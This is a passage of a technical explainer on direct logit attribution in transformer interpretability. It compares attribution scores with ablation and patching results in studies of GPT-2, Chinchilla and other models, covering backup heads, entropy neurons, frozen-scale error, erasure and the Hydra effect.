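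These results don't explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", so Wang and colleagues patched backwards from the name movers to find out. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 write a signal at the last position that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. They get the signal from earlier heads, which act at the second "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. The four steering heads did not have a large direct effect on the logits. But when Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with those from prompts where the two people had swapped roles, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16.

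Studying the steering heads also led to a way to make the model fail, which the name movers' scores alone would not have revealed. If the model relies on repetition, mentioning Mary a second time should make it choose the wrong name more often. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of prompts, compared with under 1% without the extra sentence.

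### What happened when the name movers were gone

Wang and colleagues next knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts with unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name should come next, but not which name. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads writing the right name. They kept eight of these as "backup name movers", using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the original name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to the repeated name. The two heads that had favoured the wrong name now pushed less against the right one, and head 10.7 even pushed slightly towards it.

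McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose after this ablation. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total rise. These two heads lower the score of a name that earlier layers already predict, so without the name movers they have less to lower. The backup heads, by contrast, attend to the right name and copy it once the name movers' output no longer draws their attention away from it.

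It is unclear why a model would learn this. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of the suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so at least the weaker form does not require dropout.

The 5% figure is consistent with the attribution, because the name movers wrote the answer in the original run and other heads wrote it after the ablation. But it would be wrong to conclude from the scores that GPT-2 small needs these three heads.

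The opposite test, knocking out every head outside the circuit, went better. Wang and colleagues' full circuit of 26 heads, including the backups, kept 87% of the logit difference. However, a search found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, so the circuit does not completely explain the behaviour.

### Heads that write towards the wrong answer

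Head 10.7 reliably lowers the score of the right answer on the name task, but McDougall and colleagues found that it lowers the model's loss on OpenWebText. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict " love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes " war" more likely. This often removes a bad guess on ordinary text, but it hurts on the name task because the copied token is the right answer.

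DLA suited this head because most of the head's effect on the loss came through its direct path to the logits. McDougall and colleagues showed this by ablating that path and the paths through later components separately. They also found from the weights that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, if the head attends only to that token, the token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most.

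In the main test, the researchers deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the result with ablating the head's whole direct effect. They used KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the effect. The attribution and intervention results agree well here, but the sign of the head's score on the name task was a poor guide to its usefulness.

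A negative score can also point to a real fault, as it seems to in a study of acronyms. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, used activation patching to find eight heads in GPT-2 small that predict three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer (". The model did as well as before when they replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages.

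The same researchers looked for failures in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Using patching, they identified heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 as the most important for the third letter. They then used gradients to search for third words that make the model choose a wrong letter, and collected 1,000 prompts containing such words. Words beginning with A or S were heavily overrepresented. On the prompts whose third word begins with A, the outputs of all three heads pointed away from the right letter, with 10.10's doing so by far the most. When the researchers projected 10.10's output onto the directions of all the capital letters, it pointed towards "Q".

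The patching shows that head 10.10 matters when the model gets the acronym right, but not that the head causes the errors. The attribution towards "Q" makes that explanation plausible, but the main text doesn't test it by ablating the head on the prompts that the model gets wrong. The other two heads also wrote against the right letter on these prompts, so removing 10.10 might not be enough to correct the answer.

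### Tests on larger models

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied DLA to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 5,200 components (attention heads and MLP layers). They used multiple-choice questions from six topics of MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, and scored each component by how far it raised the correct letter's logit above the average logit of A, B, C and D. When the scores were averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution.

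Lieberum and colleagues then tested these components one at a time, patching in each one's output from a question with a different answer and letting the later layers recompute. The total effects followed the DLA scores "only somewhat". The two components with the highest scores had much smaller total effects than their scores suggested. The researchers had no satisfying explanation but mentioned three possibilities: later layers may weaken logits that are too strong, mixing two prompts may have side effects, or the frozen scale may distort the scores.

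Head 18 in layer 24 had the opposite discrepancy, with a total effect far above its score. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the last position, where later heads use it to find the matching letter. When Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 components at once from one question into another, they recovered most of the accuracy on the new answer, as the scores implied. The set of components chosen by DLA was therefore good, but its scores did not rank them well by importance.

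Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, compared attribution with intervention in five open-weight models: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Phi-4. They studied the point where a model writes a plus or minus sign while computing a 4×4 determinant or integrating by parts. They collected 3,253 solutions, some with a wrong sign and some correct, and fed each one back to the model that had written it. At the token before the sign, they measured how much each MLP layer contributed to the written sign's lead over the other sign. They used 1,000 solutions to choose which layers to target and kept the other 2,253 for testing.

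In every model, DLA gave most of the credit to late MLP layers, and the same layers contributed to both right and wrong signs. Layer 79, the last in Llama, supported whichever sign the model was writing, whereas layer 75 in Qwen pushed towards minus even when the model wrote a plus. When Llama wrote a plus in a determinant, layer 79 added an average of 2.99 logits to the plus sign's lead if the plus was wrong and 3.38 if it was right. The corresponding averages for layer 75 in Qwen were −0.72 and −1.02.

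To test these layers, Agarwal and colleagues removed the part of each layer's output that lay along the direction separating minus from plus. Removing it from a single layer usually changed little, but removing it from five layers together cut the wrong sign's lead on the held-out determinants by 4.25 logits in Llama and 2.52 in Qwen, a larger drop than for any of 40 random sets of five layers. The five-layer removal had almost no effect in Mistral and Phi.

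They also tried to change the written sign by subtracting the minus direction at the selected layers. On integrals, the strongest subtraction flipped 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in Llama but only 4 of 108 in Phi. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 of 923 across all the models and tasks. On determinants, the intervention also flipped 131 of 138 minus signs that Llama had written correctly, so it did not specifically correct errors.

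The result for Phi is the hardest to reconcile with DLA. The wrong sign's median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 15 highest-scoring layers with averages, the lead fell by only 1.34. They attribute the small drop to Phi's large margins and to redundancy, meaning that many layers write the same sign. But redundancy among those 15 layers can't fully explain it, because the ablation replaced all their outputs at once. Other components may have compensated. The averages may also have still favoured minus, since mean ablation keeps whatever a layer writes on every input.

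### Why the highest scores go to late layers

The components found important in these studies are mostly in the later layers, largely because of what DLA measures. One reason is that DLA's sum includes only what components write at the position where the model predicts the name. The heads that detect the repeated "John" write at an earlier position, so they have no term in the sum.

The four heads that steer the name movers write at the last position, but they affect the prediction mainly by influencing later heads, as the earlier head in an induction pair does. A component in the last block has few or no later layers to influence, so it can affect the prediction almost only by changing the logits directly.

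Lieberum and colleagues note that the final layers contribute most of the length of Chinchilla's final residual stream. Because DLA divides each vector by the final scale, a vector from an early layer may receive only a small attribution, even if it was large compared with the stream when it was written and strongly influenced the layers just after it.

*How Alignment Routes* (2026) uses DLA to rank the 1,152 attention heads in Qwen3-8B by their contribution to the difference between refusing a request and answering it. On a set of 24 prompt pairs, a head in layer 35, the last layer, ranked first. A head in layer 17, which the paper identifies as the trigger for refusal, ranked 149th on that set and 292nd on a larger set of 120. A researcher who kept only the top 50 heads for further tests would have missed it on both sets.

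Components in the middle of a network can score highly in DLA when they already write in terms of the output tokens. The highest-scoring head in Chinchilla is in layer 40 of 80. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used DLA to find heads in the middle layers of a model that places digits in a grid under Sudoku-like rules. These heads lower the logits of digits that already appear in a given row, column or box. Mean ablation gave consistent results. For one head that covers columns 4 to 6, the suppression effect was 1.43 logits in the target region and −0.17 in a control.

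DLA also finds components that other rankings miss. Many methods look for retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a text, by checking where each head attends. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that this works when a head copies a word literally but fails when it transforms what it reads. Scoring heads by what they write towards the answer finds both kinds of head. It is probably reasonable to follow Wang and colleagues, who found the components that write the answer and then used patching to trace what those components depend on.

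### From a set of prompts to text in general

A component's high average score on a set of templates also doesn't show how often it does the same thing on other prompts. Head 10.10 is a backup name mover in one study and a copier of capital letters in another. Both descriptions may be special cases of a broader copying role, but we can't tell from either set of prompts. When Lieberum and colleagues changed the answer labels in their questions from letters to the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly, and the heads that had picked the correct letter no longer seemed to contribute.

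The choice of prompts can change how heads rank, even within one task. In *How Alignment Routes*, resampling the 24 prompt pairs changed which heads were in the top ten. The overlap between the lists (shared heads divided by distinct heads) was 0.66.

McDougall and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring head 10.7 on a broad sample of web text, which let them make a claim about its main role in GPT-2 small, not only its role in sentences about Mary and John. Even for this head, they could not say precisely when it suppresses a token or by how much.

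## How large the frozen-scale error is in GPT-2, and components that act through the scale

In GPT-2 small, the error from freezing the scale averages about half the direct effect of an attention head. This estimate comes from only one experiment on the logits of single tokens, where a tiny change in scale can produce a large error. A few neurons in the last layer act mostly through the scale, so DLA misses most of what they do.

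### Why researchers freeze the scale

The best reason to freeze the scale is that the components' contributions then add up to the logit. Freezing it also gives each direction in the residual stream a fixed effect on each logit at a given position, whichever component wrote it.

Freezing the scale is convenient for work with sparse autoencoders, which learn many directions, called features, and approximate each activation as a sum of a few of them. With a frozen scale, a feature's effect on a logit is its strength multiplied by a known number. Baroni and colleagues describe a constant scale as the most common way of dealing with LayerNorm in such research, and cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, as an example. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, trace how features influence one another and draw the result as a graph. In any such graph, the problem arises at every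 LayerNorm between two features, because a single fixed number can describe one feature's influence on the other only if the path between them is linear.

Researchers who freeze the scale generally know that doing so is an approximation. Heimersheim's blog post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* lists DLA among the places where LayerNorm causes "annoyances and inaccuracies".

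A second argument for freezing the scale is that it doesn't vary much. At most positions in GPT-2, the residual stream gets longer from block to block at a similar rate, so ordinary tokens have broadly similar scales at the same depth. The main exceptions are the first position and end-of-text tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the length of the stream at the first position jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in a single attention layer, close to ten times the length at other positions. GPT-2 small has a similar jump in layer 2. Baroni and colleagues add in a blog post that in both models the length falls back towards its original value in the last layers.

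This second argument is weaker than it looks. DLA uses the scale recorded at the position being analyzed, so it would work just as well if scales differed tenfold between positions. It requires the scale at that position to stay about the same when a component is removed. Similar scales on different texts are some evidence for this, since the components write different things on different texts. But the stream could have the same length everywhere and still become a tenth shorter whenever one large component is removed. Stable scales matter more for replacing the scale with one constant for all inputs, as in the experiments that removed LayerNorm.

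The error formula can be used to estimate the error for a head whose output is a tenth as long as the final residual stream. If the output is at right angles to everything else in the stream, removing it shrinks the scale by 0.5%. If the output has a cosine of 0.3 with the final stream, removing it shrinks the scale by 2.5%. If the other components together give the token a logit of 20, the errors are about 0.1 and 0.5 respectively, which could easily be as large as the head's own contribution.

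### The 49% measurement

Baroni and colleagues calculated the DLA and the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They took the sequences from the Pile after filtering out those with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. They scored each head by its contribution to the logit of the actual next token.

They summarized the gap as a normalized mean absolute error (NMAE):

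$$\text{NMAE}=\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \text{DLA}_i-\text{DE}_i\rvert}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \text{DE}_i\rvert}\times 100\%$$

The NMAE is the average size of the error divided by the average size of the direct effect. It would be 0% if DLA always equalled the direct effect, and 100% for a method that gave every head a score of zero.

| Version of GPT-2 small | NMAE | 95% confidence interval |
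|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% |
| Vanilla fine-tuned (LayerNorm kept) | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% |
| LayerNorm-free | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% |

The last row shows zero because a LayerNorm-free model divides by a constant, so removing a head can't change the scale, and the two quantities are the same by definition. The result is a useful check on the code, but any model without a varying scale would give the same result.

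The vanilla fine-tuned model controls for the extra training that the LayerNorm-free model received. Its error is higher than the original model's, but the two intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence that fine-tuning made DLA less accurate. The comparison does show that fine-tuning alone doesn't remove the error.

The intervals are much wider than one would expect from the sampling of texts alone, given 512,000 token positions. They probably reflect large differences between heads, or a few positions with extreme values.

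The first position of each sequence is a likely source of such extremes. An early attention layer writes a very long vector there, and since the stream later shrinks back, later layers must write something close to its opposite. If one head wrote most of the long vector, subtracting its output from the final stream leaves the opposing vector uncancelled and sharply increases the scale. This affects only one position in 512, but an error 50 times the usual size there would raise the average by about a tenth. Baroni and colleagues excluded the first position when they set a target scale for fine-tuning, but they don't mention doing so for the attribution experiment.

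### How to read the 49%

The figure is the total error divided by the total effect, so it doesn't imply that DLA is off by half for a typical head. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 2 logits, which DLA misses by 0.1, and nine other heads have direct effects of 0.1 each, which DLA misses by 0.15 each. The errors add up to 1.45 and the effects to 2.9, so the NMAE is 50%. Yet DLA is accurate to within 5% for the head a researcher would care about, while its error for each of the other nine is larger than the effect it is estimating.

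The NMAE would also be 50% if DLA were off by exactly half for every head. But Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportional relationship between the error and the direct effect, which is a reason to doubt that the error is this uniform. It is also why they divided one average by the other instead of averaging the ratios. The lack of proportionality is consistent with the algebra. A head's own contribution to the token does not appear in the error formula, so heads with small effects can have errors as large as those of other heads. DLA's relative error is probably below 49% for many of the heads with large scores, though the published average can't confirm this.

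The absolute values also don't show whether DLA overstates the effects of most heads, understates them, or does some of each. This matters because many studies use DLA only to rank heads, and the ranking would barely change if DLA overstated every head's effect by a similar amount.

The experiment measured the logit of one token, whereas most studies of single behaviours use a logit difference. The same change in scale should usually cause a smaller error in a logit difference, but this is an inference from the error formula and not a measurement.

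A smaller error in logits does not guarantee a smaller percentage error, because the direct effects may shrink too. In the earlier four-coordinate example of how DLA differs from the direct effect, the NMAE over the two components is 75% for the logit of X and 40% for the logit difference between X and Y, but with other vectors the difference could have the larger NMAE.

It is also possible that the logits in the experiment were already centred, since TransformerLens can centre the unembedding as it loads a model. If the researchers loaded GPT-2 that way, an offset shared by all tokens had already been removed and can't account for any of the 49%. Baroni and colleagues define both quantities with the unembedding matrix and don't mention centring it. The slides for the 2026 conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, describe the comparison as an error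 over 1,000 examples and mention neither centring nor logit differences.

The figure also depends on how a head is removed. Baroni and colleagues subtract the head's whole output, including the constant part it writes on every text. That part contributes to the stream's length, so subtracting it changes the scale even when the head does nothing specific to the text. Replacing the output with its average would keep the constant part. The scale would then probably change less for many heads, and the error might be smaller too, but the effects in the denominator would also change.

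Finally, the 49% is a distance between two definitions of a contribution, neither of which includes what later layers do with a head's output.

Researchers don't have to rely on the average. Once the run is recorded, calculating a direct effect takes one subtraction, one new scale and one dot product, without running the model again. Reporting the direct effect beside the DLA for the particular heads and logit difference under study is more informative than a correction based on all 144 heads.

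### Neurons that barely touch the logits

Entropy neurons are the clearest example of components whose effects are hidden by freezing the scale. The entropy of a model's output measures how spread out its probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely, so researchers often use low entropy as a rough sign of confidence.

Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed that some neurons in GPT-2 have large output weights but very little effect on the logits when their weights are projected through the unembedding. They speculated that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) independently identified the same neurons and found that raising their activations changes the entropy of the output more than raising those of other neurons. They named these "entropy neurons" but left open how the neurons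 change the entropy and what they do on ordinary text.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) addressed both questions in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They first searched for entropy neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small. They projected each neuron's output vector onto the unembedding directions of all the tokens, adjusted for vector length, and calculated the variance across the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron raises or lowers all logits by about the same amount, and a uniform shift doesn't change the softmax output. A few of the low-variance neurons also had very large output weights. This suggests that the weights are useful, because language models are usually trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that should otherwise have shrunk them.

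The obvious suspect was the final LayerNorm, since it is the only step between the last MLP layer and the unembedding. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation $n_i$ with its average $\bar n_i$ over a sample of text. If $w_i$ is the neuron's output vector, the final residual stream changes from $x$ to

$$x^{-i}=x+(\bar n_i-n_i)\,w_i$$

They then calculated the loss twice, first letting LayerNorm compute a new scale from the altered stream and then keeping the scale from the original run. For each, they averaged the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens of C4, a public collection of web text.

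Stolfo and colleagues call the second quantity the "direct effect", which is confusing beside Baroni and colleagues' use of the term for an effect that includes the new scale. The names "full effect" and "frozen-scale effect" avoid the clash. Because these neurons are in the last MLP layer, the full effect contains only a neuron's own contribution to the logits and its influence on the scale. The share that depends on the scale is

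$$1-\frac{\text{frozen-scale effect}}{\text{full effect}}$$

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last layer, the frozen-scale effect and the full effect did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and for some of the six the frozen-scale effect was a small fraction of the full effect. Stolfo and colleagues point out that an analysis based on direct logit attribution could easily miss this.

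The share compares averages of absolute values, so it doesn't strictly divide the effect into two parts. On a given token, a neuron's contribution to the logits and its effect on the scale may push the loss in opposite directions, in which case freezing the scale would make the effect look larger. Still, a large positive share is good evidence that the scale matters.

The result for the random neurons also bears on the 49% measured for heads. The short vectors that single neurons write don't by themselves explain why the two effects match, because when a component is small, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to its effect. Other differences between the experiments may matter more. The neuron test measures loss, which doesn't change when all logits shift equally, and it replaces each activation with its average, which leaves the constant part of the neuron's output in the stream. Both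 choices make the error from freezing the scale look smaller than in the test for heads. Neurons and heads may also differ in how their outputs line up with the rest of the stream, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A part of the stream that the unembedding ignores

Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix to explain how a long vector can have almost no effect on 50,257 logits. The decomposition finds 768 perpendicular directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream, each with a singular value that measures how strongly writing in that direction affects the logits as a whole. The values drop sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th direction, which leaves about a dozen directions in which a component can write a long vector and hardly change any logit. A matrix's null space is the set of directions it maps exactly to zero, and Stolfo and colleagues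 call these dozen directions an "effective null space". All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions.

A vector in this space still counts towards the length of the stream. Suppose an entropy neuron writes a vector half as long as the rest of the stream and at right angles to it. The scale grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12, and every logit shrinks to 89% of its former value, leaving aside the constant biases. If one token's logit was 4 higher than another's, the difference falls to about 3.6, and the first token is now 36 times as probable as the second instead of 55 times. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less confident.

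DLA gives this neuron a score of zero for every token. The scores still add up correctly because the neuron shrinks every other component's score by 11%, but they don't show which component caused the reduction.

In practice, the neurons leave the order of the tokens almost unchanged. When Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons in Llama 2 7B over 4,000 tokens, those whose effect depended on LayerNorm changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed which token was most likely.

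The researchers also found entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. In each model, they took the 1% of directions with the smallest singular values and measured how much of every last-layer neuron's output lay there. Neurons that wrote mostly into this space tended to be the ones whose effect depended on the scale. Freezing the scale removed about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

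Entropy neurons appear in Llama 2, which uses RMSNorm, so they don't depend on the mean subtraction in LayerNorm. It is less clear why the models differ. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout contributes, because it encourages a model to store information redundantly. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout. The unembedding matrix had smaller singular values in the version with dropout, and the gap was widest for roughly the last ten. This suggests that dropout enlarges the space that entropy neurons use. However, the comparison covered only one pair of small models and didn't test whether more entropy neurons had formed.

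Models can also adjust their confidence without using the scale. In Pythia 410M, Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. A model's less confident predictions tend to favour common tokens, so moving the output towards the overall token frequencies usually makes it less confident. DLA can detect these neurons because they write to the logits directly, but their purpose may be hard to see from the scores. Neuron 23.417 lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, yet this brings the model's output closer to the overall frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur.

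### What entropy neurons do on ordinary text

Entropy neurons have a small average effect on the loss. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, entropy fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by about 0.1%. They describe the difference as thirtyfold in their paper but roughly tenfold in the blog post. They report that the neurons matter much less in the largest GPT-2 models, possibly because the unembedding's null space is less clearly defined there. These small effects are compatible with the high share in Llama 2 7B, since a neuron can act mainly through the scale and still have little effect overall.

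Average effects are misleading because the neurons help on some tokens and hurt on others. Stolfo and colleagues examined neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest in GPT-2 small, by reducing its activation to the average wherever it was higher. They found that the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right, but prevented a much larger loss when the model was confidently wrong. In one text from C4, for example, GPT-2 small confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron is active and reduces the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B behaves similarly.

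This hedging is clearest on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues wrote out 100-token passages twice, so that a model with induction heads could predict the second copy almost perfectly. Loss and entropy both dropped in the second copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed considerably. When the researchers kept neuron 11.2378 from rising above its average activation in the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been substantially reducing the model's confidence. On natural text with repeated six-token phrases, the largest drop was about 20%.

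To find out what activates neuron 11.2378, they disabled three induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text, which such heads often attend to when there is nothing to copy. Disabling head 5.1 alone reduced the neuron's activation considerably. Disabling heads 5.5 and 6.9 as well brought it close to its level in the first copy.

So an induction head affects a repeated token in at least two ways. It directly raises the logit of the token it has found, which DLA measures. It also helps to activate a neuron that shrinks every logit, including that token's. This second effect is indirect, so neither DLA nor the head's direct effect includes it.

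## Experiments on what direct effects leave out

A component's DLA can understate or overstate how much a prediction depends on it, because later layers may build on its output or cancel it. Ablation takes the later layers into account, but they often compensate for part of what was removed. Experiments have found all three effects, in models ranging from a four-layer transformer to one with 7 billion parameters.

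### Small scores with large effects, and the reverse

A head can have a DLA near zero and still matter greatly, as the heads that steer GPT-2 small's name movers do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found the same pattern for whole layers of a larger model. Ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no DLA.

DLA can also overstate a head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of " Paris", and a later component reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. DLA gives the head 1.0 and the later component −0.7. The sum is correct, but removing the head would lower the logit by only 0.3, because the later component would have nothing left to cancel. If the later component cancelled the full 1.0, DLA would still give the head 1.0, even though the head would have no net effect on the logit.

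Erasure occurs when a later component reads an earlier component's output and writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues speculated that models do this to free up space in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons and head outputs. The definition requires the later component to read the earlier one's output because two components can also write opposite vectors when both respond to something earlier. In that case, removing one would leave the other unchanged.

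### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a small GPT-2-style model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. To track how much of a component's output $b$ was still present in a vector $a$, they used the projection ratio:

$$\text{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

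If a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is later (2, 5), the ratio is 1, so the stream still contains all of the head's output, along with other material. If a second head then adds (−1.8, 1), the stream becomes (0.2, 6) and the ratio falls to 0.1. Computing the ratio with the second head's output in place of the stream gives −0.9.

The researchers calculated the ratio for every component on 300 random samples of the model's training data. The clearest case was L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, both counted from zero). The ratio rose from about 0 to about 1 when L0H2 wrote its output, and stayed close to 1 throughout layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2, the median ratio was 0.12.

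Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. In a quarter of cases they removed 70% or less, and in another quarter they removed at least 113%, leaving a remainder in the opposite direction.

To check that these heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input that the six heads used to compute their value vectors. They left the residual stream itself unchanged, so L0H2's output could still reach the rest of the model. This patch raised the median ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91, so the erasure by the six heads depends mostly on their reading L0H2's output. The ratio fell later in the patched model, which suggests that components after layer 2 also erase some of that output.

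To see how this affects DLA, the researchers took the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 training samples and calculated each head's contribution to their logit difference. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading L0H2. The contributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.702, and the line of best fit had a slope of −0.613, meaning that the erasing heads cancelled, on average, about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

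This slope is shallower than the patch would suggest. In the patch, the heads removed about 0.79 of L0H2's output by reading it, and an exact negative copy of that size would give a slope of about −0.79. The heads probably don't write an exact scaled copy. The correlation also leaves about half of the variance unexplained, so one can't correct L0H2's score on a particular token by multiplying it by 0.39.

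### A score that doesn't depend on the text

Janiak and colleagues then constructed prompts on which DLA would be misleading. They searched for tokens whose unembedding directions consistently lined up with L0H2's output. For each of four such tokens, they wrote a prompt that made that token the model's top prediction.

| Text | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
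| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
| The first lines of a Python class, up to "def" | double underscore | get | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, L0H2 had a substantial DLA in favour of the top prediction. The researchers then replaced the head's input with its input on each of 300 random, unrelated texts of the same length. The head's DLA hardly changed, and it favoured " bottom" over " top" just as much when its input contained no information about a cupboard. The same replacement drastically changed the DLA of the head that had scored highest on each prompt.

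They conclude from this that L0H2 does not directly contribute to the four predictions. The patching experiment alone doesn't establish that, because a head that pushes towards " bottom" on every text could still be raising the logit of " bottom", as a bias does, and removing it would then make " bottom" less likely. The conclusion becomes plausible when the experiment is combined with the earlier result that layer 2 removes most of what L0H2 writes. Ablating L0H2 on these four prompts and measuring the model's actual logits would have been a more direct test.

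Janiak and colleagues note that they studied only one head in one model, and they don't identify what the model uses L0H2's output for before erasing it. They advise testing DLA on varied prompts, particularly ones with different correct answers, and using activation patching alongside it. Varied prompts would have exposed L0H2. If the right answer were " top" in half of the prompts, the head's constant push towards " bottom" would count against the right answer in that half and average out. Varied prompts would not expose a head whose output changes with the answer before later layers erase it, so detecting such a head would require activation patching.

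### Erasure between neighbouring layers

More recent evidence suggests that some form of erasure is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of WikiText, treating each block's attention and MLP output as a single vector. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart did not.

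If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote. That is much weaker than the erasure of L0H2, but it occurs several times on nearly every token. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's output and found that the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly, so the opposition isn't just a coincidence. The pattern was missing early in OLMo 7B's training and had begun to appear about a fifth of the way through.

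GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern, possibly because of dropout. It therefore probably does not affect most DLA results on GPT-2 small, although that model does have heads that suppress what earlier layers predict. In the five families with the pattern, it was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, where DLA scores tend to be small. In the middle layers of a Llama model, part of one layer's DLA score will still probably reappear with the opposite sign in the next layer.

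### The Hydra effect

The total effect should reveal erasure, because ablating the first component also removes the later component's response to it. But later layers may also respond to an ablation by compensating for the lost contribution. McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model with 32 layers and RMSNorm.

They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, including one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. At the last position, they calculated each attention and MLP layer's contribution to the centred logit of the model's most likely token. They call this the direct effect, but it is DLA as defined here because they held the normalization scale fixed. They then applied resample ablation to each layer, replacing its output with its output on another prompt from the dataset, and averaged the results over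 15 such prompts.

For most prompts and layers, the effect of ablation was smaller than the DLA, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the last layers.

The researchers saw why when they looked at individual prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Several later MLP layers also lowered the answer token's logit less than before, because they had been partly cancelling layer 18's contribution and now had less to cancel.

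To measure the total compensation, the researchers added up the changes in DLA of all the layers after the ablated one. An attention layer's DLA predicted this compensation best at layer 23, where a linear regression explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost logit was restored. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating an attention layer with a DLA of 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

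After ablations in early layers, later attention layers contributed more to the compensation than MLP layers did. After ablation at layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less. The 70% therefore includes more than the Hydra effect in the narrow sense, in which one attention layer compensates for another.

The difference matters because erasure and takeover can give the same DLA and the same total effect. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two simple circuits in which a component writes a number and a later layer responds:

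| Circuit | Run | Component writes | Later layer writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Ordinary | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Erasure | Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover | Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takeover | Ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |

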